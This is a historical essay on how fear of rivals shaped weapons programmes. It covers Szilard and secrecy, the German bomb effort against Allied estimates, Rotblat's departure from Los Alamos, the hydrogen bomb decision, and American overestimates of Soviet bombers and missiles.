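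Szilard may have gotten that habit partly from Wells. He recalled that Hahn's discovery made everything Wells had predicted seem "suddenly real". But Rabi took the danger seriously too, and Szilard mentions no novel in his account of Rabi. Szilard had also been expecting the worst long before he thought about atoms. In 1930 he moved all his money out of Germany because of one banker's speech, and when he lived in Berlin he kept two packed suitcases in his room. He might have feared a chain reaction even without the influence of fiction.

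### Secrecy and its side effects

If the novel did strengthen Szilard's wish for secrecy, its immediate effect was a little restraint in publishing. He wrote to Joliot-Curie on 2 February 1939 to propose that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and he and Fermi asked the *Physical Review* to hold back their papers. The arrangement collapsed when Joliot-Curie's group published in March. Szilard still wanted to withhold the papers, but George Pegram, his head of department, ruled against him, partly because a physicist in Illinois already seemed to know the results. Pegram took this as a sign that the results were out, but the physicist had heard them from Szilard, who had sworn him to secrecy.

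Asking people to keep quiet also alerts them that there is something to keep quiet about. Wellerstein thinks the campaign failed as censorship but got other physicists thinking about weapons, and left behind a system for vetting papers. The review of Lanouette's biography describes how, in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing in journals and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. The reviewer believes that this letter persuaded Stalin to start a programme and so began the arms race. This may overstate the letter's influence, since Soviet spies had been reporting along the same lines. The connection to Wells is also indirect, because by 1942 the American government was running the censorship. But Flerov did take the silence as evidence that a bomb was feasible, which Szilard had not foreseen.

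### Two presidents and their entertainment

Fiction can also reach people who already have power. In the film *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into an American air defence computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) reports that Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983. The following Wednesday, he interrupted a White House meeting on arms control to describe the plot and asked General John Vessey, his senior military adviser, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". Fifteen months later, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government communications and computers.

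Kaplan worked from interviews with participants and from papers in the Reagan Library. The documents are consistent with his story but don't confirm its central scene. The White House's *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983) places the president at Camp David on 3 June. Reagan's own *Diary Entry* (1983) for 8 June mentions the meeting with congressional leaders, a basketball team and some good poll figures, but no film. He did sometimes record how a film affected him, as in October, when he wrote that *The Day After*, a television drama about nuclear war, had left him "greatly depressed". But a busy man can leave an anecdote out of his diary, so the omission is only slight evidence against the story.

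A more useful document is an early draft of the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a CIA official's covering note dated 7 September. A member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question. The official wrote that adding computers changed the policy's scope significantly. Both the timing and the addition of computers fit the idea that the film influenced the policy. But the government was revising an existing policy, and the draft was written by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and had its own reasons to care about computers. The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information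 Systems Security* (1984), opens with the rapid growth of microelectronics.

Long before the film, Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Pentagon, had explained in a 1967 paper how outsiders could get into shared computers. Officials largely ignored him. In 1980 he told the screenwriters of *WarGames* that their plot was plausible. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer and was the main author of the directive, was a friend of Ware's and knew that the NSA was already breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems. The film probably led a president to ask about the risk, which Ware's paper had not done. The resulting policy was meant to protect computers, but Congress overrode it because it put the NSA in charge of private computers as well as the government's own. Nothing here suggests that the film hastened state hacking,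 which was already well under way.

Bill Clinton read Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997), in which a terrorist releases an engineered virus in New York. Newspapers reported in 1998 that it had alarmed him enough that he asked officials whether such an attack was possible, and in May of that year he announced new measures against biological terrorism. These reports rest largely on what officials told journalists, and Clinton had already signed a directive on terrorism in June 1995, three months after a Japanese sect released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The novel may have made him more interested in biodefense, but it is hard to say whether it did more than that, and even harder to estimate its effect on spending.

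### Who remembers, and who does not

When Szilard made his tapes, he was recalling events from more than a quarter of a century earlier, and by then it was well known that Wells had predicted the bomb. The Spectator had already remarked in August 1945 on how often people were quoting Wells. A physicist who remembered reading the novel would naturally give it a larger place in his story after Hiroshima than before. The letter to Hirst shows that Szilard did not invent the connection later, but it is not evidence of the fear he later attached to it.

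The story also suited Szilard, who liked to say that people didn't need to be much cleverer than others to succeed, only a day earlier. Wellerstein describes him as proud of being ahead of his time. Szilard had pushed for the bomb and then campaigned against its use, so he had good reason to remember that he had seen the danger from the start. That does not make him dishonest, and he was candid about forgetting the book for a year. The makers of *WarGames* have a similar stake in the story of the president and the general. MEL Magazine tells that story in nearly the same words as Kaplan, so it does not count as a second source.

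Participants' accounts leave out the readers who did not act on what they read. Nobody has counted the physicists who enjoyed *The World Set Free* and went back to their experiments, and they had no reason to mention it in their memoirs. The novel had been on sale for nineteen years before Szilard conceived of the chain reaction at a traffic light, and he too had read it and carried on with other work until Rutherford's speech. According to Ahmed, Winston Churchill had read all of Wells's novels twice, but he did not start a bomb programme in the 1920s.

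## Fear of a German atomic bomb compared with what Germany was doing

Those who urged Britain and America to hurry because they feared a German bomb relied on a rival estimate, a judgement of how far an opponent has got with a technology. Historians can check this estimate more directly than they can check Szilard's memory of a novel, because the Allies captured Germany's laboratories, about 400 secret reports and most of its leading nuclear scientists as the country collapsed. The estimate was badly wrong by 1944, though it had been much closer to the truth in 1940.

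### What Germany was doing

Germany began first. Ord dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April 1939, and a secret project in the war office followed at once. When war broke out that September, the Army Ordnance Office, which developed and bought the army's weapons, took control of the project. The historian Mark Walker (2014) writes in *Eine Waffenschmiede* that it also took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. So the Uranium Committee received broadly accurate reports in 1940 that a Berlin institute was working on uranium.

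Germany's best chance of building a bomb came in the summer of 1940. That June, American physicists published evidence that uranium exposed to neutrons turns into a new, long-lived element, later named plutonium. Specialists could infer that it would split as readily as uranium-235, and it is much easier to extract because chemists can separate it from uranium. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) compares what this route required with what the Manhattan Project used. It concludes that Germany might, with a great deal of luck, have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 if it had begun an all-out effort by about mid-1940. A uranium bomb was never within reach. By the end of the war, the American plants that separated uranium-235 were using close to 1 percent of the country's electricity, and Germany generated less than a third as much electricity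 as the United States.

Germany did not pursue the opportunity. France had just fallen, and a new weapon seemed unnecessary. The head of the Ordnance Office, a trained chemist, had killed himself in April during a dispute over ammunition, and his successor had no ties to science. The introduction and conclusion of an army report from February 1942 praised the new explosive, but the technical chapters, which drew on 140 secret reports, recorded no work on it. Germany also had no cyclotron (a particle accelerator) big enough to make plutonium for study. Popp and colleagues call this neglect one of the great unsolved riddles of the story.

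By then the war in Russia was going badly. In December 1941 the army had been ordered to drop research that would not produce results in time, and it handed uranium back to the civilian Reich Research Council. In June 1942 the physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three to five years, according to GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Germany also held back because raw materials and labour were short and because Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, could not rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Speer offered support for a small reactor instead, which Gottstein says made Heisenberg very happy.

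Belfield describes this as a decision against a bomb programme. Popp and colleagues argue that there had never been a programme to cancel, because nobody had asked the physicists for a design or estimate to base one on. Either way, the effort was tiny. It cost perhaps 10 million marks over the war, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket, which Speer backed after giving up on the bomb.

Historians still argue about how hard the German scientists tried. Walker believes they did what they could with the materials they had, knowing that reactors and isotope separation were both paths to a bomb. Popp and colleagues reply that nobody in Germany did the calculation that took Frisch and Peierls a few days in Birmingham. Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn’s Copenhagen*, thinks people exaggerate German ignorance. He points out that the Ordnance Office correctly estimated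 in 1942 that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. The measurement that ruled out graphite, the best-known German blunder, may not have been a mistake, since Popp and colleagues cite newer work that finds it correct for the less pure graphite available in Germany. None of these writers claims that Germany made an industrial effort.

### What the Allies believed

At first the Allies had little evidence beyond Germany's reputation. Manhattan Project physicist Leona Marshall Libby, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, remembered that "everyone was terrified that we were wrong, and the Germans were ahead of us". This fear was reasonable in 1939 and 1940. The Germans had discovered fission, they had started early, and in 1940 they captured the world's only large plant for heavy water, which can replace graphite in a reactor.

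The first reassuring evidence came from journals. German scientists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, and a bomb project would have needed many of these scientists full-time. Peierls, who had co-written the original British warning, read this literature for the first few years of the war and concluded that Germany had "no crash program". Late in 1941 his colleague Klaus Fuchs, who was also a Soviet spy, examined a German paper on separating isotopes and thought it of little practical value. In August 1942 the two men reviewed the previous six months' papers and again found little cause for alarm. Peierls therefore had good evidence against the warning's premise by the time the United States began its rush to build a bomb.

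In Washington, fear of a German bomb and spending on an American one rose together. Groves, who took charge three months after Speer's meeting with the physicists, later said he had to assume a German effort with full state support "unless and until we had positive knowledge to the contrary". In March 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote to a security officer about a paper by two of Heisenberg's co-workers that had just appeared in a German journal. Taken at face value, the paper suggested the Germans were very far behind. But Oppenheimer warned that the ignorance it showed might be deliberate or feigned, as Fuchs had warned in 1941 that the isotope paper could be a "blind". These cautions were reasonable, but they meant that signs of German weakness could reduce the fear only a little, since a clever enemy hiding its progress would have produced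 the same signs.

The fear was therefore most justified in the summer of 1940, when a German plutonium bomb was still barely possible and the Allies were spending the least on their own bomb. By the time American spending peaked in 1944, Germany had no competing effort to build one.

Ord finds it puzzling that Britain and America seem to have done so little spying on the programme they feared. They were willing to take risks, since they repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian heavy-water plant. Even the Soviet Union spied on German atomic work in 1940, because it thought Germany was the most likely country to build a bomb. Groves's rule may explain part of the American neglect. If only positive proof of German inaction could change the plan, a little more information was not worth much. But the rule does not explain the British neglect, because Britain began with the same fear and had no equivalent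 of Groves.

Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) makes the bolder claim that the atomic age might never have begun if the British had shared what a Norwegian informant told them in the summer of 1942. By its account, the informant said that German heavy water was going to only two addresses, the Berlin institute and a factory in Leipzig, which showed that the work was still experimental. The informant's report may well have been accurate, but the conclusion is doubtful. One of the addresses was the institute the Americans already feared, and small experiments in 1942 could have grown into something larger by 1944, as they did in Chicago.

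Better information about German physics might have increased the alarm. In about May 1942, Heisenberg's group in Leipzig built an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than its builders fed into it. Fermi's group in Chicago reached the same point a month or two later. A spy in the Leipzig laboratory could truthfully have reported that Germany was level or slightly ahead. To learn that Germany was not racing, the spy would have needed to know about Speer's budget, or notice that the Leipzig reactor held 570 kilograms of uranium and that nobody in Germany was building anything much bigger.

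### Alsos and Farm Hall

Groves eventually set up the Alsos mission, which followed the advancing armies through Europe to find out how far Germany had got. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where the Nazis had given university posts to several leading scientists. HistoryNet reports that the scientists would not talk but had left papers. That month the mission's scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

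In the summer of 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and recorded them with hidden microphones. According to *Bomb Apologetics* in Physics Today, the scientists believed they were far ahead of the Allies. When they heard about Hiroshima on 6 August, Heisenberg suggested that the story came from "some dilettante in America". Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* describes how their disbelief gave way to excuses. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the official's son whom Einstein had mentioned to Roosevelt, said they had failed because the physicists did not want to succeed. Otto Hahn immediately said he did not believe that, and a younger colleague, Erich Bagge, later called the claim absurd. Heisenberg gave a more ordinary reason, saying that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men.

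People have drawn the conclusions they wanted from these transcripts. Physics Today's *The Elusive Truth of Farm Hall* describes how Goudsmit used them to argue that the Germans had not understood the physics, and how Groves used them to justify dropping the bomb on Japan. The transcripts are poor evidence of what anyone wanted in 1940, since the speakers already had their reputations to think about. They are much better evidence that the Allied bomb surprised the speakers, which fits Wellerstein's observation that the Germans did not fear an Allied project the way the Allies feared a German one.

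Germany was at war and knew the basic science, but it did not fear a rival's bomb and did not rush to build its own. That supports the idea that fear drove the American effort. But Germany also had nothing like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, and Popp and colleagues consider that lack the greatest obstacle. Because Germany had neither the fear nor a comparable sign that a bomb was feasible, its case cannot show which mattered more.

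### Rotblat and those who stayed

In 1939 Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, saw that a bomb might be possible. He tried to put it out of his mind, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease" (quoted in The Independent). He later joined the British team at Los Alamos because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he explained why he left. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reprints part of it as *Rotblat Account*.

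Rotblat's doubts began in March 1944, when Groves came to dinner with the family Rotblat was living with and said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words. Thousands of Russian soldiers were dying every day in the fight against Germany, and he felt that he was betraying an ally. He also inferred from his own work that if the Americans, with all their resources, were taking this long, the Germans would not be first. In a recollection printed in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he explained that he stayed for a while in case the Germans found a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had given up long before, and he asked to go home.

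The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded with a thick file that accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could show that the agents had invented conversations, and the chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed on Christmas Eve. Belfield quotes Ellsberg as saying that the authorities kept Rotblat quiet by threatening to deport him, whereas Rotblat's own account describes the false file and an order. In either case, his colleagues did not hear the argument that might have persuaded some of them to leave too.

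Most of the scientists might have stayed anyway. Rotblat asked colleagues for their reasons before he announced his decision to leave, and again in later years. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all of these people scientists with a social conscience, and said they were a minority. The majority, by his account, were content to let others decide what to do with their work. This is one man's memory after forty years, and he had an interest in the contrast between himself and those who stayed, but he also wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if it happened again.

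None of the reasons he heard concerned Germany. The bomb's purpose had changed during the project. *The Race for the Bomb* quotes Wellerstein, who describes a gradual shift from a deterrent against Germany to a weapon for first use against Japan. Popp and colleagues add that by 1944 the project had become so large and expensive that stopping was out of the question. Fear of Germany had helped get the factories built, but once they were built, the government no longer needed that fear to keep the project going.

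### Was starting a mistake?

Belfield calls the race illusory, and he is right about the facts in Germany. Wellerstein agrees that there was no true race. He dislikes the popular story that the world narrowly escaped a Nazi bomb, because it hides the moral questions on the American side.

Christian, a commenter on Belfield's essay, objects that this is partly hindsight. He argues that when people are very uncertain about an enemy, scepticism is not obviously the right response, and they should weigh the possible outcomes, including that a murderous regime would get nuclear weapons first and permanently dominate Europe or more. He thinks even a small chance of that could justify the project. Belfield largely agrees. He calls the actions of 1939 to 1942 defensible, but adds that accurate information would have been useful in 1942 or 1943, and that the build-up continued after it arrived in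 1944.

They agree more than they seem to, because one is judging the decision and the other the outcome. A town that evacuates before a flood that never comes may still have decided well. Captured German files can show that the estimate was wrong, and the dates on Peierls's reports can show when somebody could have known better. Neither can show that the scientists were unreasonable to worry in 1940, because the files record only what Germany did, not how likely it was to do something else. How small a chance of a German bomb would still have justified rushing to build one first depends on the decision rule.

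The flood comparison stops fitting once the danger has passed, because evacuees go home and the Americans kept working. The American decisions are not equally defensible. Expanding research in October 1941 was easy to justify, because the German army still ran its project and nobody in Washington could tell how far it had got. Building factories in 1942 is harder to judge, but Christian's argument still supports it. The argument gives much weaker support for continuing over the next two years, when the Americans could have studied the German journals as Peierls had but, as far as anyone knows, never did so systematically. After Strasbourg it gives no support, and anyone who wanted to continue needed a different argument, about Japan or the Soviet Union. Another commenter said the tragic part was carrying on after the German programme had shut down.

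### How many years early?

Belfield's guess of a decade matters to his argument because he thinks international control of nuclear weapons might have had better prospects if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953.

The start of that decade is well supported. Wellerstein argues that the Americans barely finished in time, and that a delay of a few months would have left them without a bomb to use in the war. Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much without credible reports of a German project, or the Soviet Union making a comparable effort without the American example. If he is right, there would have been no bomb in the summer of 1945 without the reports about Germany.

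The evidence is thinner for the years after 1945, but later bomb programmes offer a rough guide. If Washington had kept uranium research at its 1941 level until the war ended and then built a bomb at the wartime pace, which took three years from Groves's appointment to Hiroshima, it would have had one in 1948. Britain, a poorer country working in peacetime, got its first bomb in 1952, seven years after the war. The Soviet Union took four years, and Ord reports that spying is usually estimated to have saved it one or two more. These figures suggest a delay of three to seven years.

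A longer delay is possible. Britain and the Soviet Union both knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, and a government without that proof might have put off the expense. No other major power rushed to build a bomb during the war, so the American choice looks unusual. But Belfield says the other powers held back mainly because of the cost and the likelihood that a bomb would come too late to affect the fighting. The second reason would have disappeared with peace, and the growing rivalry between Washington and Moscow would have provided a new reason to build one. A decade is therefore near the top of the plausible range. The length of the delay depends on how long the United States would have waited after 1945, which can't be estimated from what the Alsos mission found in Germany.

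## American estimates of Soviet weapons compared with later counts

After the war, the Soviet Union replaced Germany as the rival Americans feared, and unlike Germany it built nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies spent the next fifteen years estimating when it would get each new weapon and how many it would have. The government has since declassified many of these estimates, so historians can compare them with the tests and photographs that followed. The agencies sometimes overestimated Soviet progress and sometimes underestimated it.

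### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years before CIA analysts expected it. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, follows their estimates from October 1946, when they gave a range of 1950 to 1953. By July 1948, further analysis had led them to a more precise but less accurate estimate, with mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

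The analysts relied too heavily on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little good uranium ore, and they assumed this would limit the speed of its bomb programme. In 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for that much calcium was extracting uranium metal, and it was enough to produce perhaps 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts decided that Soviet ore could not support a programme of that size, and that the programme was going badly. They also used the Manhattan Project as their timetable, although the Soviets had spies and had known since Hiroshima that a bomb would work.

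The Soviet test prompted the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, to review all its work, according to a memorandum in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The review soon focused on the hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". This bomb would use a fission explosion to start a reaction that fuses heavy hydrogen nuclei, and physicists expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs.

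The commission asked its General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort. All eight members present advised against it, though they put the chance of success within five years at better than even. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon outright because they thought its dangers far outweighed any military advantage, and that mankind would be better off without "a demonstration of the feasibility of such a weapon". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke it.

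The committee also considered the argument that the Soviets might build a hydrogen bomb first. The majority thought it "by no means certain" that they would build one within a decade. It argued that an American programme would not deter them, and that the United States could answer a hydrogen bomb with its large stock of atomic ones. The committee did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report it asked for a study of how to make more bomb material and for faster work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

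This warning about the technology itself came from people of the highest technical authority and reached officials who could act on it, but it failed. Commissioner Lewis Strauss made the opposite case in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, granting that the weapon was horrible to contemplate but adding that all war is horrible. On 31 January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

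The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union followed in August 1953, which came as another shock to the Americans, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The Soviet device had only about a twenty-fifth of the power of the American one, but the Soviet Union was a real rival, since its physicists had been working on the problem since 1948. Fear of that rival almost certainly hastened the American bomb, because the Soviet atomic test of 1949 led the Atomic Energy Commission to take up the question.

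It is harder to say whether the United States would have been worse off if it had held back. The physicist Herbert York, looking back in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, thought the overruled committee was basically right. Its doubts that the Soviet Union would have a weapon within ten years look mistaken, since a Soviet test came in under four. But the members wrote before Truman announced his decision, and nobody knows how hard Stalin would have pushed if Truman had refused.

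### The bomber gap

Soviet officials encouraged the next mistake at an air show in July 1955, where they flew the same ten heavy bombers past the reviewing stand six times, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). Americans estimated Soviet production from what they had seen, and the US Air Force soon claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 of the new Bison bombers. Weapons and Warfare reports that the administration had to speed up production of the American B-52.

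In the summer of 1956 the U-2, a high-flying spy plane, made five flights over the Soviet Union. Its photographs disproved the Air Force's claim, according to CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. Belfield writes that the Soviet Union had 30 Bison bombers that year and built 93 in all.

The agencies kept forecasting a large force anyway. John Eisenhower, the president's son and aide, compared two of their estimates in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. In 1957 they thought the Soviets had 90 to 150 heavy bombers and tankers of all types, and expected 400 to 600 by 1960. In 1958 they cut the forecast for 1960 to between 100 and 200. In 1960 they counted 135, according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. Even in October 1972 there were only 195, according to the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*. The 1957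 estimate was fairly accurate about the bombers that existed, but its forecast was too high because it assumed the Soviets would want hundreds more if they could build them.

Belfield probably overstates the gap's effect in presenting the growth of the American fleet to more than 2,500 bombers as a response to it. Most of those aircraft were medium-range B-47s, which the Air Force had begun ordering in quantity years before the air show. In January 1948, a presidential commission had already called for 120 more bombers than Truman thought advisable. The gap is more likely to have accelerated the purchase of the extra B-52s.

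The shortage of Soviet bombers did not reassure people for long. Howard Stoertz, a CIA estimator, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986) that evidence of Soviet progress on missiles was arriving just as the expected bombers failed to appear. Some advisers then treated the shortage as a further sign of danger, reasoning that the Soviets had presumably moved the money from aircraft to missiles.

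### The Gaither Report

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. An ICBM could reach the United States in about half an hour. American deterrence depended on the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), and a surprise missile attack might destroy them on the ground.

President Dwight Eisenhower had already asked a panel of outside experts to study how to protect civilians. Its report, usually called the Gaither Report after its first chairman, reached the National Security Council on 7 November, four days after the second Sputnik launch. The Security Resources Panel (1957) judged that the Soviets had "probably surpassed us" in ICBM development and that the danger might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. It urged the government to increase its planned initial force from 80 to 600 ICBMs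 and from 60 to 240 shorter-range missiles. The measures it considered most urgent would cost $19 billion over five years, at a time when the defence budget was $38 billion a year.

Besides a rapid missile buildup, the panel urgently proposed several measures that would only have made the bombers harder to destroy, such as better radar, dispersal to more airfields, and crews ready to take off within minutes. It also admitted that the government had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, and asked for more intelligence collection even at some risk. The government followed this good advice, and the intelligence it collected eventually undermined the panel's own forecast.

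### Hundreds of missiles, then a few

A month later, the intelligence agencies reported in CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) that Soviet ICBM work had extremely high priority and might already be a crash programme. They expected the Soviets to have their first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The Soviets could then have 100 missiles one year after the first ten, and 500 after two years or at most three.

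These were estimates of what the Soviets could do. In August 1958 the next estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, warned in a footnote that the figures of 100 and 500 missiles were arbitrary measures of capacity, not predictions of how many the Soviets would have. American analysts had no direct evidence of preparations for production or deployment. A hurried reader could easily miss the footnote and remember only the higher figure.

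By August 1960 the agencies were forecasting the forces the Soviets would actually have, and their estimates differed widely. For mid-1961 the CIA expected 150 missiles on launchers, the Air Force 200, and the Army and Navy 50, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Nobody had positively identified an operational launch site. Army intelligence argued that the lack of identified sites was important evidence and that ignoring it led to overestimates. The other agencies mostly treated it as a gap in their coverage.

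The first successful American photographic satellite returned its film in August 1960, and within a year the agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the June estimate, still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. Belfield, following Ellsberg, says that a new estimate of 7 June 1961 put it at exactly four missiles, but the declassified documents don't support this. The June estimate's annex on the evidence, whose title Belfield cites, described Soviet testing as deliberate rather than a crash effort.

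On 21 September, the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) sharply revised the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The agencies thought the low end might mean a few launchers at the test range and perhaps at Plesetsk, the site Ellsberg names. So four may be a fair later count of the missiles at Plesetsk, but it was not the official estimate. The difference hardly affects Ellsberg's argument, because even 25 missiles could not have disarmed SAC. The date matters more, because until September the national estimate supported officials who feared that the Soviets were ahead.

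| What the agencies estimated | Date of estimate | Estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic test | August 1949 | most probably mid-1953 | 29 August 1949 |
| Heavy bombers and tankers in 1960 | 1957 | 400–600 | 135 |
| ICBMs the Soviets could have by 1961 or 1962 | August 1958 | 500 | 10–25 launchers in September 1961 |
| ICBM launchers in mid-1961 | June 1961 | 50–100 | 10–25 in September 1961 |
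| ICBM launchers in mid-1963 | September 1961 | 75–125 | 105–120 in October 1963 |

The later figures for bombers and missiles are also American estimates, but the agencies had much better evidence when they made them. The final row, which uses the count in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, suggests that forecasting improved once the agencies knew how many weapons the Soviet Union already had.

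They also worked out why the force was so small. The first Soviet ICBM was huge and depended on railways, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better model. The agencies thought the Soviet Union did have 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe.

### Did the gap bring American missiles forward by five years?

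Belfield bases his five-year figure on the date when the Soviets began their own build-up. But that measures how far ahead the Americans were, not how much later the Americans would have built missiles without the fear.

Fear of a missile gap did little to speed development of the first American ICBM. Eisenhower gave the Atlas missile top national priority in September 1955, two years before Sputnik and the Gaither Report, and the Gaither panel's baseline shows that the government already planned 80 ICBMs. Atlas flew successfully in November 1958 and entered service in the autumn of 1959. Alarm after Sputnik might have shortened the work by some months, but could hardly have shortened it by five years.

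The claim is stronger for the number of missiles built. In early 1958, soon after the alarm began, the Air Force won approval to develop Minuteman, a smaller and cheaper missile suited to mass production. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. It would probably have built far fewer, or built them more slowly, if officials had known in 1958 what they knew in 1961.

Even so, the first Minuteman went on alert in October 1962, a year after the September estimate. The fear may have started the programme, but it cannot explain why the government finished it. Gresham writes that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wanted a force the same size as the Soviet one, while the head of Strategic Air Command pressed for about 10,000 missiles. As at Los Alamos in 1944, people inside the programme had found other reasons to continue.

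In McNamara's defence, the September estimate predicted that the small Soviet force would grow significantly from late 1962, and by October 1972 the Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers. But some of that growth may have been a response to the American lead. Political scientists call this pattern the security dilemma, in which one side's precautions make the other less safe and it responds in kind. The later Soviet build-up therefore does not show that the American one was necessary.

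### Error, rivalry and elections

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger than the evidence supports, whether by honest error or out of self-interest. American estimates of Soviet missiles involved both. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the agency's estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". That defense has some merit, because the Soviets moved missile equipment at night and gave missile staff false addresses, while their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages".

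But the errors also fit the services' budget interests. The Air Force, which would own the American ICBMs, forecast 700 Soviet launchers for mid-1963. The CIA forecast 400, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, forecast 200. In September 1961 the Air Force still expected 250, more than twice the number that the agencies later counted. It is hard to attribute this to honest error alone, because the Air Force had also overestimated Soviet bombers.

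The Army and Navy estimates were the closest, but both services also had an interest in a low number, so their accuracy does not prove better judgement. Financial interest does not explain every high estimate either. The State Department, which had no financial stake in missiles, estimated 75 to 125 Soviet launchers in June 1961, more than the CIA did.

Politicians and journalists took the fear further than the agencies had. John F. Kennedy spoke of a "missile gap" in August 1958, while running for re-election to the Senate, and used the issue again in his presidential campaign. *Missile gap* describes a 1959 article in which the columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that the Soviets would have as many as 1,500 missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones. That was more than double even the forecast the Air Force made the following year. Electoral use cannot have caused the original estimates,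 which came first, but it did make them harder to contradict, particularly for Eisenhower, who could not cite the U-2 photographs without revealing the flights.

### Ellsberg at RAND

*Are you really in a race?* quotes Ellsberg's memoir of his first summer at RAND, in 1958, when secret predictions of Soviet superiority were at their height. He worked seventy-hour weeks reading classified studies. He and another young analyst did not join the generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect. When he gave an opinion in his first meeting, the strategist Herman Kahn told him he was "absolutely wrong", which delighted Ellsberg because his friends at university had argued the same way. He and his colleagues felt that they were working to save the world and that they understood the danger better than the generals or the president.

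These people were quick to criticise each other's reasoning, but that couldn't protect them from a bad number. Their arguments were about what to do if the Soviets had hundreds of missiles. The figures came from outside, largely through the Air Force, which was RAND's main sponsor, and secrecy kept most outsiders from questioning them. (At dinner parties the wives left the table so that the men could talk.)

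Ellsberg concluded that the new estimate invalidated nearly every classified study he had read or worked on. It also made him doubt that the Soviets were bent on conquest, since they had passed up the only years when missiles might have let them disarm the United States. He then contributed to an October 1961 speech in which Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, let the Soviets know that Washington had seen through their bluff. Belfield thinks the speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have helped cause the Cuban missile crisis.

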